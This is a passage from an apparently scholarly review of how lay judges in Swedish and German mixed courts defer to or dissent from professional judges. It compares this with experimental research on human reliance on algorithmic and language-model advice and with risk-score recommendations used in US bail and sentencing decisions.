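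The bottom two rows show that dissent aversion could account for most of the influence on colleagues' votes. The economists concluded that at least a third of the Left Party's influence must be sway, though their numbers for female victims give a slightly lower share, about 27%. This is a minimum because the simulation counts every case where a lone dissenter joins the majority as dissent aversion, even if the dissenter was persuaded.

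In the revised draft, the economists dropped their conclusion about the Sweden Democrats and replaced the simulation with a different way of setting limits on dissent aversion. They still thought dissent aversion might explain a considerable part of the influence, but they now found many instances in which members of both parties actually changed their colleagues' opinions. In at least one instance, a Left Party member seemed to harden the views of colleagues who disagreed with her. In the published abstract, the economists claim only that at least some of the influence changed people's opinions and affected verdicts.

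### Verdicts that a dissent count misses

In the first simulation, the votes of Left Party members alone raised the conviction rate by 11.6 percentage points in cases with female victims. One vote can decide such a case only if the other three members split two to one for conviction, so they must have split that way in at least 11.6% of these cases. Each three-to-one conviction should leave a dissenter, yet courts recorded a dissent on guilt for only 4% of defendants overall. Unless the estimates are much too high or these cases produced unusually many dissents, most of the outvoted members must have joined the majority before the court issued its judgment. In some cases, the outvoted member could have been the professional judge.

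Lay judges can therefore have a good deal of influence even when they rarely dissent. If they all followed the professional, the political parties of the lay judges assigned by lottery would not affect the verdict. Anwar and colleagues also reject the view that lay judges are inconsequential beside a professional. In Gothenburg, replacing one lay judge with another could decide whether a defendant was convicted.

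But the Gothenburg study cannot measure how much lay judges defer, because a professional judge was present in every case. A Sweden Democrat might raise convictions by 17 points in a court where lay judges never deferred. The same increase could appear in a court where that member would have raised convictions by 34 points without deference, but lay judges gave way to the professional half the time. The result rules out complete deference but is compatible with a great deal of partial deference.

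The simulation has the same limitation. It estimates what lay judges would do on their own from votes they cast after deliberating with a professional, so any general tendency to follow the judge is already in the estimates. It also cannot distinguish a lay judge who held back a dissent out of deference to the judge's authority from one who did so to avoid a fuss. The difference between 20% and 4% is thus an upper limit on dissent aversion, and some of it may be deference. The difference would also be too large if the shared random draw captured too little of the evidence that the lay judges had in common, because the simulated courts would then split more often than they should.

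Anwar and colleagues held the professional judge constant because they were interested in the lay judges' political parties, but the same records could help measure the professional judge's influence. Gothenburg assigned professional judges to cases mostly by roster, and the data include 93 of them. Some are presumably stricter than others. If the same lay judge convicts more often beside a strict professional judge than beside a lenient one in comparable cases, the professional judge must be influencing her. This comparison would not show whether the professional judge prevailed by argument or by status.

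They found, however, that lay judges with up to three years' experience reacted much more strongly to a Sweden Democrat colleague in cases with Arabic-named defendants than longer-serving ones did. The pattern for Left Party colleagues was similar but weaker. Newcomers may be easier for anyone to influence, including the professional judge, who explains the law to them before they vote. According to a court's account in a case before JO, the Swedish parliamentary ombudsman, the professional judge or a law clerk normally opens the deliberation by setting out the relevant rules, case law and legal questions.

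### Feigned consensus

Jokkala's interviews give some idea of how disagreements go unrecorded. He held four group and five individual interviews with lay judges from district courts in Stockholm County, who were nominated by established parties of the left and right. They described deliberation as a kind of bargaining. One explained that if the judge proposed three months in prison and a younger lay judge proposed six, they would agree on something in between. Such a sentence is a changed outcome in the sense used earlier, since the judge alone would have chosen three months, but the judgment records no disagreement.

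One woman, whom Jokkala calls Ida, said that somebody always sees the case a little differently. She had often objected during deliberation, and the decision had changed about twice. The other times, people said "okay" and on paper everyone seemed to agree. Jokkala calls this *feigned consensus*. Several of the others thought it improper to record a dissent except in extreme cases. The courts administration's handbook for lay judges, which stated that members of the court agree "as a rule", may have encouraged this view. One man, by contrast, found it stranger when all four members agreed on every point than when they did not, and said he dissented in about one case in three.

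Ida's account fits deference, but it also fits a habit of consensus. She kept raising objections, which a thoroughly deferential person would not do, and gave up after the discussion had gone against her. We also can't tell whether the judge or the other lay judges outweighed her. Jokkala's sample is small, and he did not set out to count anything. Still, his interviews and the Gothenburg simulation provide entirely different kinds of evidence, and both suggest that many disagreements present during deliberation do not appear in the judgment.

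Jurors give way to one another even though no judge sits in the jury room. Anwar and colleagues mention an analysis of American juror surveys by Valerie Hans and Nicole Waters, who found that more than half of the unanimous verdicts came from juries with at least one member who would have preferred a different verdict. Professional judges also give way to one another. Joshua Fischman reanalysed more than ten studies of American judges sitting in panels and concluded that their influence on one another was consistent with a strong norm of consensus. The disappearance of disagreements in Swedish courts therefore does not by itself show that lay people feel inferior to lawyers.

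The judge's claim to know the law seems to have mattered to most of Jokkala's lay judges, but in different ways. Many said they tried to fit their own opinion into the law, which leaves the judge to say how much room the law allows. Two thought they were entitled to decide against the law. One of them, Bertil, recalled a judge who told the lay judges that they were right to decide as they did, but that as a judge he had to follow the statute and dissent. The other saw no reason for a lay judge to have to rely on what the judge told him about the law. He argued that if his only task were to apply the law, he would not need a vote of his own.

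Söderholm, Regnér and Gödri-Mártis (2013) have more confidence in the written record. Inger Söderholm had led an official inquiry into the lay judge system, and she and her co-authors argue that recorded dissents show differing views clearly and openly. This is true of the dissents that members choose to record, but Jokkala is concerned with those they don't. He thinks that unanimous judgments make the law look more definite than it is, and that politicians would soon reconsider the whole system if lay judges dissented more often.

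### Acquittals carried by lay judges

When lay judges outvote the professional, Swedes call the result a *nämndemannadom*, a lay judges' judgment. The best-known example is the Solna District Court's acquittal, near Stockholm, of a man accused of assaulting his wife in 2015. *Ingen nämnd, ingen dömd* (Rosqvist, 2018) dates the acquittal to February 2018. *Controversial assault ruling sparks debate in Sweden* (The Local, 2018) reports that two lay judges voted to acquit and the professional dissented, favouring conviction. The third lay judge must then have sided with the professional, so the man was apparently acquitted only because a tie favours the defendant.

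The judgment's reasoning caused more outrage than the result. The judgment described false accusations by women who want an apartment as "not uncommon" and contrasted the man's good family with his wife's. It also found her less credible because she had gone to the police instead of settling the matter within the family, as people "in these circles" supposedly do. The prosecutor appealed, arguing that much of this was conjecture and had nothing to do with the case. The Centre Party, which had nominated both lay judges, began proceedings that could lead to their expulsion. The Liberals' justice spokesman called for an end to political appointments to the courts.

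The two lay judges did not defer to the professional judge. Another lay judge apparently agreed with the professional, so the two were not defending the community's common sense against a remote lawyer. The case shows that independence also carries a risk, because two people with the same prejudice on a Swedish panel can acquit against a judge who has assessed the evidence properly.

In *Lay judges and the Swedish rule of law*, a master's thesis, Rundberg (2022) analysed 56 criminal judgments in which lay judges had overruled the professional, and found no significant difference in how the two sides argued. Both referred to legal sources, appealed to social norms and relied on personal impressions of the details. A lawyer quoted by The Local made a more dramatic claim, that lay judges commit almost all the significant mistakes in Swedish courts, but one notorious judgment can't support it.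 Journalists notice when lay judges overrule a professional much more often than when a court agrees unanimously on a bad argument.

Drafting may explain part of this similarity, since reasons that a lawyer writes or edits will tend to sound like a lawyer's. In the Solna trial of December 2021 that the ombudsman later examined, the dissenting professional judge was responsible for ensuring that the written reasons matched what the lay judges thought. That trial also shows how little a formal deliberation can matter. One of the lay judges complained to the ombudsman that no proper deliberation took place. He and the other two had said they would acquit as soon as the hearing ended, and the professional judge fell ill before the court met to discuss the case. On his account, all three had decided against the judge before hearing the judge's arguments in a deliberation, which is the opposite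 of what one would expect from timid assessors.

### Party nomination and proposals for reform

Jokkala's lay judges denied that party politics affected their decisions. Some thought that life in different parties gave them different experience, but they associated political judging with extremists. The Gothenburg results suggest that their denial may have been largely true of themselves but not of the system. They all came from established parties, and in Gothenburg members of the large centrist parties seldom moved verdicts in a particular direction. The strong effects came from parties further from the centre. But a lay judge is badly placed to notice such an effect in her own decisions, because she never sees how the same case would have ended with a different lay judge.

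The lay judges are also not full-time politicians. Anwar and colleagues searched for Gothenburg's lay judges online and found that about half had never sat on any other political committee. Party nomination seems to bring people with different convictions into court even if they are not very active in the party. This helps researchers detect lay influence. If Gothenburg's lay judges had all thought like its professionals, the verdicts would have been the same whoever sat, and researchers could not have told whether the lay judges had any influence.

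It is less attractive for defendants, because the result of a trial should not depend on whether a Sweden Democrat happens to be on duty. The government's proposals at the time of the study included moving the appointment of lay judges away from elections and looking into how to recruit some of them outside the parties. Anwar and colleagues point out that this would reduce the bias only if the new recruits thought differently. They also warn that reducing the role of lay judges would change verdicts, which it would not do if lay judges merely followed the professional judge.

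The government had appointed Söderholm in May 2012 to review the whole system, and her inquiry appeared as SOU's *Nämndemannauppdraget* (2013). It aimed, as its subtitle indicates, for broader recruitment and more qualified participation. Recruitment was an obvious concern, because in 2010 only 16% of Sweden's lay judges were under 45 and 46% were over 65.

Since 2006, Swedish law has required lay judges to be suitable for the office and allowed unsuitable ones to be suspended or dismissed. No official statistics exist, but the legal newspaper Dagens Juridik (2024) found that courts had begun proceedings to dismiss at least 42 lay judges in 2023 and that 15 had been suspended. The chairman of the lay judges' national association called the figures a record and ruinous for the system. The reasons for these cases were crimes and other misconduct, not dissent. Still, a lay judge who knows that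 the court can have her removed, or that her party might expel her over a judgment, has another reason to hesitate before disagreeing with the professional judge.

A separate proposal concerns the courts of appeal, where two lay judges have sat with three professionals in criminal cases since 1977. If the three professionals agree, they can outvote the lay judges, as in some German administrative courts. In the law thesis *Nämndemän i hovrätten*, Ehrnrooth (2025) argues that lay judges have become harder to justify there because these courts increasingly review the district court's decision instead of trying the case again. Critics add that the lay judges are expensive and have little influence. Ehrnrooth concludes that the courts' changed role counts against keeping them, but wants a thorough inquiry before any reform so that the public does not come to see the courts as elitist.

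If Sweden followed this advice, it would remove lay judges from the courts where they are in the minority and keep them in the district courts, where they can outvote the professional judge. But only professionals would then review the cases in which lay judges had done so, including any appeal by a prosecutor against an acquittal like the one in Solna. Professional judges in the district courts could also warn their lay colleagues more credibly that a decision would not survive an appeal.

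### Finland, Norway and Denmark

Evidence from the other Nordic countries is much thinner. In 2015, Anwar and colleagues knew of no comparable study of real jury verdicts except their own earlier work on two Florida counties, so their Gothenburg results had no Finnish, Norwegian or Danish counterpart. The best-known work on Finland is *Lawyers and Laymen on the Bench* (1992), by Hannu Tapani Klami and Merva Hämäläinen. It was published more than twenty years before parliament adopted the present panels of one presiding judge and two lay judges, so its findings may not apply to them.

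Lay judges hold a larger share of the seats in Norway's courts of appeal than in Sweden's, with five on each panel alongside two professionals. Norwegian professional judges, prosecutors and victims' lawyers would prefer three professionals and four lay judges. Most lay judges want to keep the present numbers, but a large share would also prefer three and four. Some worry that the panel may now have too little legal expertise, although they think the professionals still handle the cases soundly. The lay judges who would give up one of their own seats for another professional are showing considered trust in professional knowledge, but their preference does not show whether they defer to the professionals during deliberation.

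## Experiments on deference to judges and to machine advice

An experiment can separate deference from persuasion, which can't be done in a real court. A researcher can ask people for their opinion first, give them all the same advice and vary only whom they believe it comes from. Psychologists and computer scientists have often done this with machine advice. Controlled studies of judges and lay assessors are scarcer and mostly address related questions.

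### Experiments with judges and assessors

Glöckner and Landsberg ran decision experiments with German assessors, but their figure of four to five percent for disagreement with the judges comes from assessors' memories of real service. The answers that Iberl and Kinzig (2023) collected from nearly 9,000 assessors for *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess* also rest on such memories.

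Other experiments tested professional judges. According to Machura, the German criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann concluded from his experiments that they tend to follow the prosecutor's opinion. An earlier chapter by Schünemann and Bandilla, *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions* (1989), discussed how judges process information and form opinions. Perseverance is the tendency to keep a first view despite later evidence against it. Rönnau fears that people who read the case file will do this.

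If Schünemann is right, legal training does not prevent people from following someone else's view, and deference by assessors is more dangerous because an assessor who defers only to the judge can still adopt the prosecutor's mistake. If the judge adopts a prosecutor's mistake half the time, and the assessor then follows the judge 80% of the time, the assessor adopts the mistake in 40% of the cases where the prosecutor is wrong. But judges may follow prosecutors partly because prosecutors drop weak cases and are usually right about the rest, so following them is not always an error.

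#### What a first proposal does to a sentence

In a small German panel, the presiding judge often proposes a sentence before the assessors give their views. The closest experimental evidence on this practice concerns anchoring, the tendency to move a numerical estimate towards a number just considered. In a review of anchoring in the courtroom, Englich reports that judges move their sentences towards the prosecutor's demand. Defence lawyers also move their recommendations towards it, apparently without noticing, and expertise does not reduce the effect.

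The number can affect a sentence even when it doesn't come from anyone with authority. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals throw dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. The dice were loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who had thrown a 9 chose 7.8 months on average, and those who had thrown a 3 chose 5.3. The average sentences differed by about 2.5 months, or 42% of the six-month difference between the dice totals.

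A number rolled with dice can anchor people's judgments, even though nobody defers to dice. So if assessors end up close to the judge's proposal, some of their movement may be anchoring, and they might have moved almost as far if another assessor had proposed the same figure. Since expertise doesn't protect against anchoring, an assessor who names a figure first should also be able to influence the judge.

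It is less clear whether speaking first is always better than speaking last. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that critics of German procedure assumed, without testing it, that the first of two sentencing demands has more influence, when the last could have the advantage instead. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, varied the order of evidence and whether people had to give a provisional assessment of the facts. As the title states, they recommend that the defendant speak last. A presiding judge who both opens the deliberation and sums it up would have the advantage over the assessors whichever position has more influence.

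Anchoring also applies much better to sentences than to guilt, because a judge who says "guilty" gives the assessors an opinion and probably some reasons, but no number. An experiment on guilt would need to record each assessor's initial verdict, have a judge speak first in some panels and last in others, and then count how many assessors changed their verdicts.

### How to measure reliance on advice

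For numerical questions, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an assessor would impose 10 months, the judge recommends 20, and the assessor settles on 16. She has moved 6 of the 10 months between her initial figure and the judge's, so the weight is 0.6. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It is above 1 if she moves beyond the advice and negative if she moves away from it. Researchers often cut such values off at 1 and 0.

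If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. This is useful for studying deference because the calculation leaves out cases of real agreement, which an outvoting rate includes.

Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If ten assessors each move 60% of the way towards the judge's figure, the average is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if six adopt the judge's figure and the other four ignore it, and those four may go on to dissent.

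A verdict of guilty or not guilty has no halfway point, so researchers instead measure how often people switch when their first answer differs from the advice. The earlier illustration of courts A and B used a similar figure. An experiment can measure this directly because it records the first answer before anyone can change it.

Neither measure isolates deference. A person may move toward the advice because the adviser gave a good reason, because the number acted as an anchor, or because she trusts the adviser. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher has to give two groups identical advice labelled as coming from different sources. The difference in how much weight the two groups give the advice is the effect of the source.

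#### What weight would be right

A high weight may also be sensible. If the assessor's and the judge's estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the judge's estimate is

s² / (s² + j²)

where *s* is the typical size (standard deviation) of the assessor's errors and *j* that of the judge's. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the assessor's errors are typically 4 months and the judge's 2, it is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. The assessor who moved from 10 months to 16 would then have given the judge too little weight.

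Like the earlier weights for votes, this formula applies only where there is a correct answer, which a sentence may not have.

### Aversion and appreciation

Early experiments seemed to show that people distrust machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether their bonus should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Before choosing, participants saw the forecasts and results of the model, the person, both or neither. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

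Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported almost the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice, and guessed again. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people.

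If we apply these weights to a prison sentence, an assessor who starts at 10 months and receives advice of 20 would end at 13 months if she thinks the advice came from people and at 14.5 if she thinks it came from an algorithm. The algorithm label would account for 1.5 of the 4.5 months she moved in the second case. She would have moved the other three even if she thought the advice came from people, so it would be misleading to call the whole movement deference to a machine.

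The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the model err, while Logg and colleagues showed their participants no such errors. Lay assessors are usually in the same position as Logg's participants, since they seldom learn that a judgment they joined with a judge was wrong. Members of a hypothetical tribunal with an AI interpreter probably would be too, because events do not prove an interpretation of a founding text wrong as they do a forecast.

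Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, rather than between its estimate and another person's. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both findings matter for a court, because a lay member who disagrees with an adviser has to weigh the advice against her own opinion, and one with expertise in the subject may resist even good advice.

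*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

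This last result is the encouraging one for lay members, because it suggests that people who really are better at a question can often tell when to overrule a machine. People who are worse at it lose accuracy both by overruling correct advice and by accepting mistakes. Lay members might be better at a juror-like question, such as whether a witness was frightened, and worse at a technical legal one, though most of the experiments tested neither.

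### Legal advice from language models

Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) tested legal advice more directly in *Objection Overruled!*, which reports three experiments with 288 lay people. Participants read answers to legal questions, written by lawyers or by a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on them. They were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers' when they did not know the source, but about equally willing to act on either when they knew it. In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two apart and scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

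Participants who didn't know who wrote the advice could not have been deferring to its author, so their preference for the model's advice must have come from the text itself, perhaps from its style or apparent thoroughness. Telling participants the source removed the model's advantage, so the experiment gives no sign of special deference to machines. The word "lawyer" was not enough to make people prefer the lawyer's advice, though one might have expected it to be if professional status were decisive.

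However, the ratings are a weak guide to how a lay assessor would vote. The participants had not formed their own opinion before reading the advice, so nobody could measure how far it moved them. They also only said what they would do about an imagined problem. A lay assessor who has sat through a hearing already has a view, so deferring would mean giving it up.

### Persuasion by AI

Studies of persuasion do record people's opinions before and after a debate or message. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or the language model GPT-4. In some debates the opponent had basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons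 where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, it was about as persuasive as a person.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes language models persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These gains were larger than those from tailoring messages to the individual. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

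When a listener cannot check a factual claim, it is hard to tell whether she has been persuaded or has deferred. If she accepts the claim, she does so because she trusts whoever made it, as an assessor may trust a judge's account of the usual sentence for an offence. A lay member could therefore give way to a well-informed but partly wrong adviser while believing that the reasons alone had persuaded her.

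In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human*, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an argument's perceived source affects how well it persuades. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then discussed it with a language model that argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and others they were talking to a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups.

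This is close to the test that a real court cannot provide, since the same kind of adviser made the arguments under two labels, "AI tool" and "expert". The result favours persuasion over deference to machines as the explanation, but participants may have deferred to both labels. A third label, such as "another member of the public", would have shown whether expertise mattered. The participants were also giving up beliefs that conflicted with strong evidence, whereas members of a tribunal usually disagree about cases in which reasonable people can differ.

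### Groups advised by a machine

Most experiments on machine advice test one person at a time, but an assessor sits in a group, and a fellow assessor who shares her doubts might give her the confidence to resist the advice. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* Participants recruited online predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Groups followed the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups did overrule a mistaken recommendation, they were more confident in doing so than individuals were.

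So discussion alone did not protect people from a machine's mistakes, possibly because the model's answer gave group members an easy point to agree on, as a judge's opening proposal may do in a German panel. If one member supports the machine and another doubts it, the doubter already appears to be outnumbered two to one. The experiment does not establish that this is why the groups relied more on the model. A better test would record each member's answer before the discussion.

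The model in this experiment was also an adviser outside the group. An AI interpreter with a seat and a vote would take part in the deliberation, answer objections and help form majorities. On a panel of one interpreter and two lay members, the interpreter and one lay member could outvote the other. Experiments with machine advisers are therefore better evidence of how people treat a recommendation than of how they would treat a machine colleague.

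### Can explanations or a first opinion reduce automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Having the machine give reasons may not prevent this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explanations on three tasks, one of which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. People and the AI system were about equally accurate on their own. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct, and final decisions were no more accurate than when people saw the recommendations alone.

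Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with advice from an AI system. Explanations reduced mistaken reliance on the advice when they made checking it much easier than solving the maze alone. If an explanation was as hard to follow as the maze itself, people had little reason to read it, and it did not help.

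This makes sense of the contrast with the law school questions. People can check a highlighted path through a maze by tracing it with a finger, but refuting a plausible argument for a wrong answer takes about as much work as answering the question. Legal explanations vary in the same way. A judge's claim is easy to check if the judge points to the sentence in the statute that settles the matter, but not if the judge summarises twenty earlier decisions.

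In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources they could check, or when its explanation contradicted itself, which was a sign that the answer needed checking.

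One assessor in Germany seems to have worked out this remedy on his own. In an interview study that Iberl and Kinzig cite, a judge described an assessor who refused to agree to a deal between the judge, prosecution and defence until he had read the case file.

#### Committing to an opinion first

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people stop and think. One delayed the advice, and the other showed it only when people asked for it. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy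 hard thinking benefited more than others.

Committing to a first opinion can also make people reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with the findings less often, whether these were right or wrong. When they disagreed with the findings, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

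A small calculation shows when this is harmful. Suppose a person's first answer differs from the machine's in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the person follows the machine in 80 of them. Suppose also that requiring a recorded first opinion reduces this to 60, whether or not the machine is right.

| In the 100 disagreements, the machine is right in | Correct decisions if the person follows it 80% of the time | Correct decisions if the person follows it 60% of the time |
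|---|---|---|
| 70 cases | 62 | 54 |
| 50 cases | 50 | 50 |
| 30 cases | 38 | 46 |

Resisting the machine's advice therefore helps only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree. An ideal measure would reduce reliance only where the machine is wrong. If the person in the first row still followed the machine in 80% of the 70 cases where it was right, but in only 60% of the 30 cases where it was wrong, they would make 68 correct decisions.

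Recording first opinions is also useful in a court, even if it does not improve accuracy. The panel, and perhaps a later researcher, can see whether anyone disagreed, and two assessors who share a view can find that out before the judge speaks.

Asking people to argue against themselves may help lay judges less than professional judges, or not at all. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) gave 239 professional and 372 lay judges at Swedish courts a mock case in which an eyewitness had a previous conviction. The judges assessed how relevant the conviction was to the eyewitness's credibility, and the researchers tested whether giving reasons for and against would reduce bias. The technique helped the professionals slightly and had no observable benefit for the lay judges. However, both groups showed little bias on average, so the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect.

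### How well the two bodies of work match

Studies of mixed courts count five kinds of disagreement. Experiments on machine advice measure some of these much better than court studies do, but the other kinds have no equivalent in these experiments.

| In studies of mixed courts | In most experiments on machine advice |
|---|---|
| Difference in first opinions | The first answer, recorded before the advice and compared with it |
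| Voiced disagreement | No equivalent, because participants do not discuss the case |
| Recorded dissent | No equivalent, because each participant decides alone |
| Outvoting the judge | No equivalent, because the machine has no vote |
| Changed outcome | A final answer that differs from the machine's advice |

The match is closest for sentencing, because a sentence is a number, an assessor usually has a rough figure in mind, and the judge's proposal serves as advice. A researcher could calculate a weight of advice for assessors in a mock trial as Logg and colleagues did for guesses from a photograph. The researcher would still need to compare the result with the effect of a proposal from someone without legal training, because some of the movement toward the judge's figure would be anchoring.

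Forecasting experiments are less comparable to disputes about what a legal text means. In a forecasting experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and can tell sensible reliance from automation bias. Lawyers may disagree about a statute even after the highest court has ruled, so researchers usually treat a court's ruling as correct. Dickert, Herbig and colleagues (2011) did this in *The More the Better?*. They asked 137 people, including German lay judges and law students, whether offenders in eight real cases had acted with premeditation, and compared the answers with the rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. This measures agreement with the court, so a lay judge who disagreed for a good reason would count as wrong.

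The social setting differs even more. An assessor may work with the same judge repeatedly, whereas most participants in an experiment use an unfamiliar system for less than an hour. Participants also have no reason to defer to a program out of courtesy, so experiments on machine advice separate trust from politeness better than studies of courts do.

The laboratory experiments also involve no defendant. Machura found that assessors in the administrative courts voiced a different opinion more often when they thought a party had been treated unfairly or expected an unjust result, although he did not find this in his study of criminal assessors. Someone choosing ingredients for a meal has no comparable reason to insist on their own view. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how readily lay members would accept a machine's view of a case that troubled them.

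An experiment comparing deference to judges with deference to machine advice would not be difficult to design. Panels of two lay people would watch the same short hearing, and each person would privately record a verdict. Every panel would then receive the same reading of the law, with the same reasons, attributed to a professional judge, an AI system or another lay member. The panels would discuss the case and then vote, with half hearing the reading before the members spoke and half afterwards. The researcher could compare how often people changed their verdicts under each label, and whether members resisted the reading more often when both had privately recorded the same verdict than when they had differed.

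## Courts and agencies that already use algorithmic recommendations

For years, judges have received algorithmic recommendations about bail and prison, and child-protection workers have received them about whether to investigate a family. Researchers have counted how often these officials depart from the recommendations and, in a few places, tested whether the departures improved the decisions.

Nearly all these officials are professionals, and the algorithm advises them without voting, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how lay members would treat a machine. But some of the studies show what officials would have decided without the recommendation, whereas researchers of mixed courts have had to reconstruct lay members' independent views from people's memories.

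Most of the recommendations come from risk scores, which are typically weighted checklists. An official adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and the recommendation depends on whether the total is above or below a cutoff. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these tools in *Man and Machine* and could identify only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The scores are much simpler than a language model, and they predict behaviour instead of interpreting law.

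### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

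Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a formula's recommendation. They knew the recommendation in every case, so they could count how often the judge's decision differed from it, even when the judge had not seen it.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
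|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Departed towards leniency | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Departed towards severity | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the formula in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the 75% agreement in the table's second column would therefore have occurred anyway, though it might look like deference without the first column for comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the trial who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in this table 70% is the agreement rate for cases where the judge had not seen them.

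On these figures, the recommendation changed the judge's decision in about one in five cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed. This is close to the rate in imaginary court A, where lay members gave way in 20% of disagreements. The one-in-five figure is a net one, because seeing the recommendation may also have pushed the judge away from it in some cases.

It is harder to tell whether the recommendations improved the decisions. If a person stays in jail because he can't pay cash bail, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge gave signature bonds to fewer of these people after seeing the recommendation, the judge must have demanded cash from correspondingly more of them. So the researchers could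 estimate the change in each kind of error without knowing the total number of errors. They found no significant change, and no clear sign that the judge had become better at overriding the recommendation in the right cases.

The formula alone would have demanded cash bail from more people who didn't need it, so the judge's lenient departures from it had some justification. How much depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judge working alone is clearly preferable to the formula only if demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly giving someone a signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35.

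These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found some evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. These effects could partly cancel out in the average.

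### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score in 2002 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. The judge could still impose the usual sentence without giving written reasons.

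Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, except that only those below the cutoff received the recommendation. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they still sentenced more than half of the defendants who received it more severely than it advised.

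The two economists then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform. Total incarceration did not change for eligible defendants, because shorter sentences for those with low scores offset longer ones for those with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

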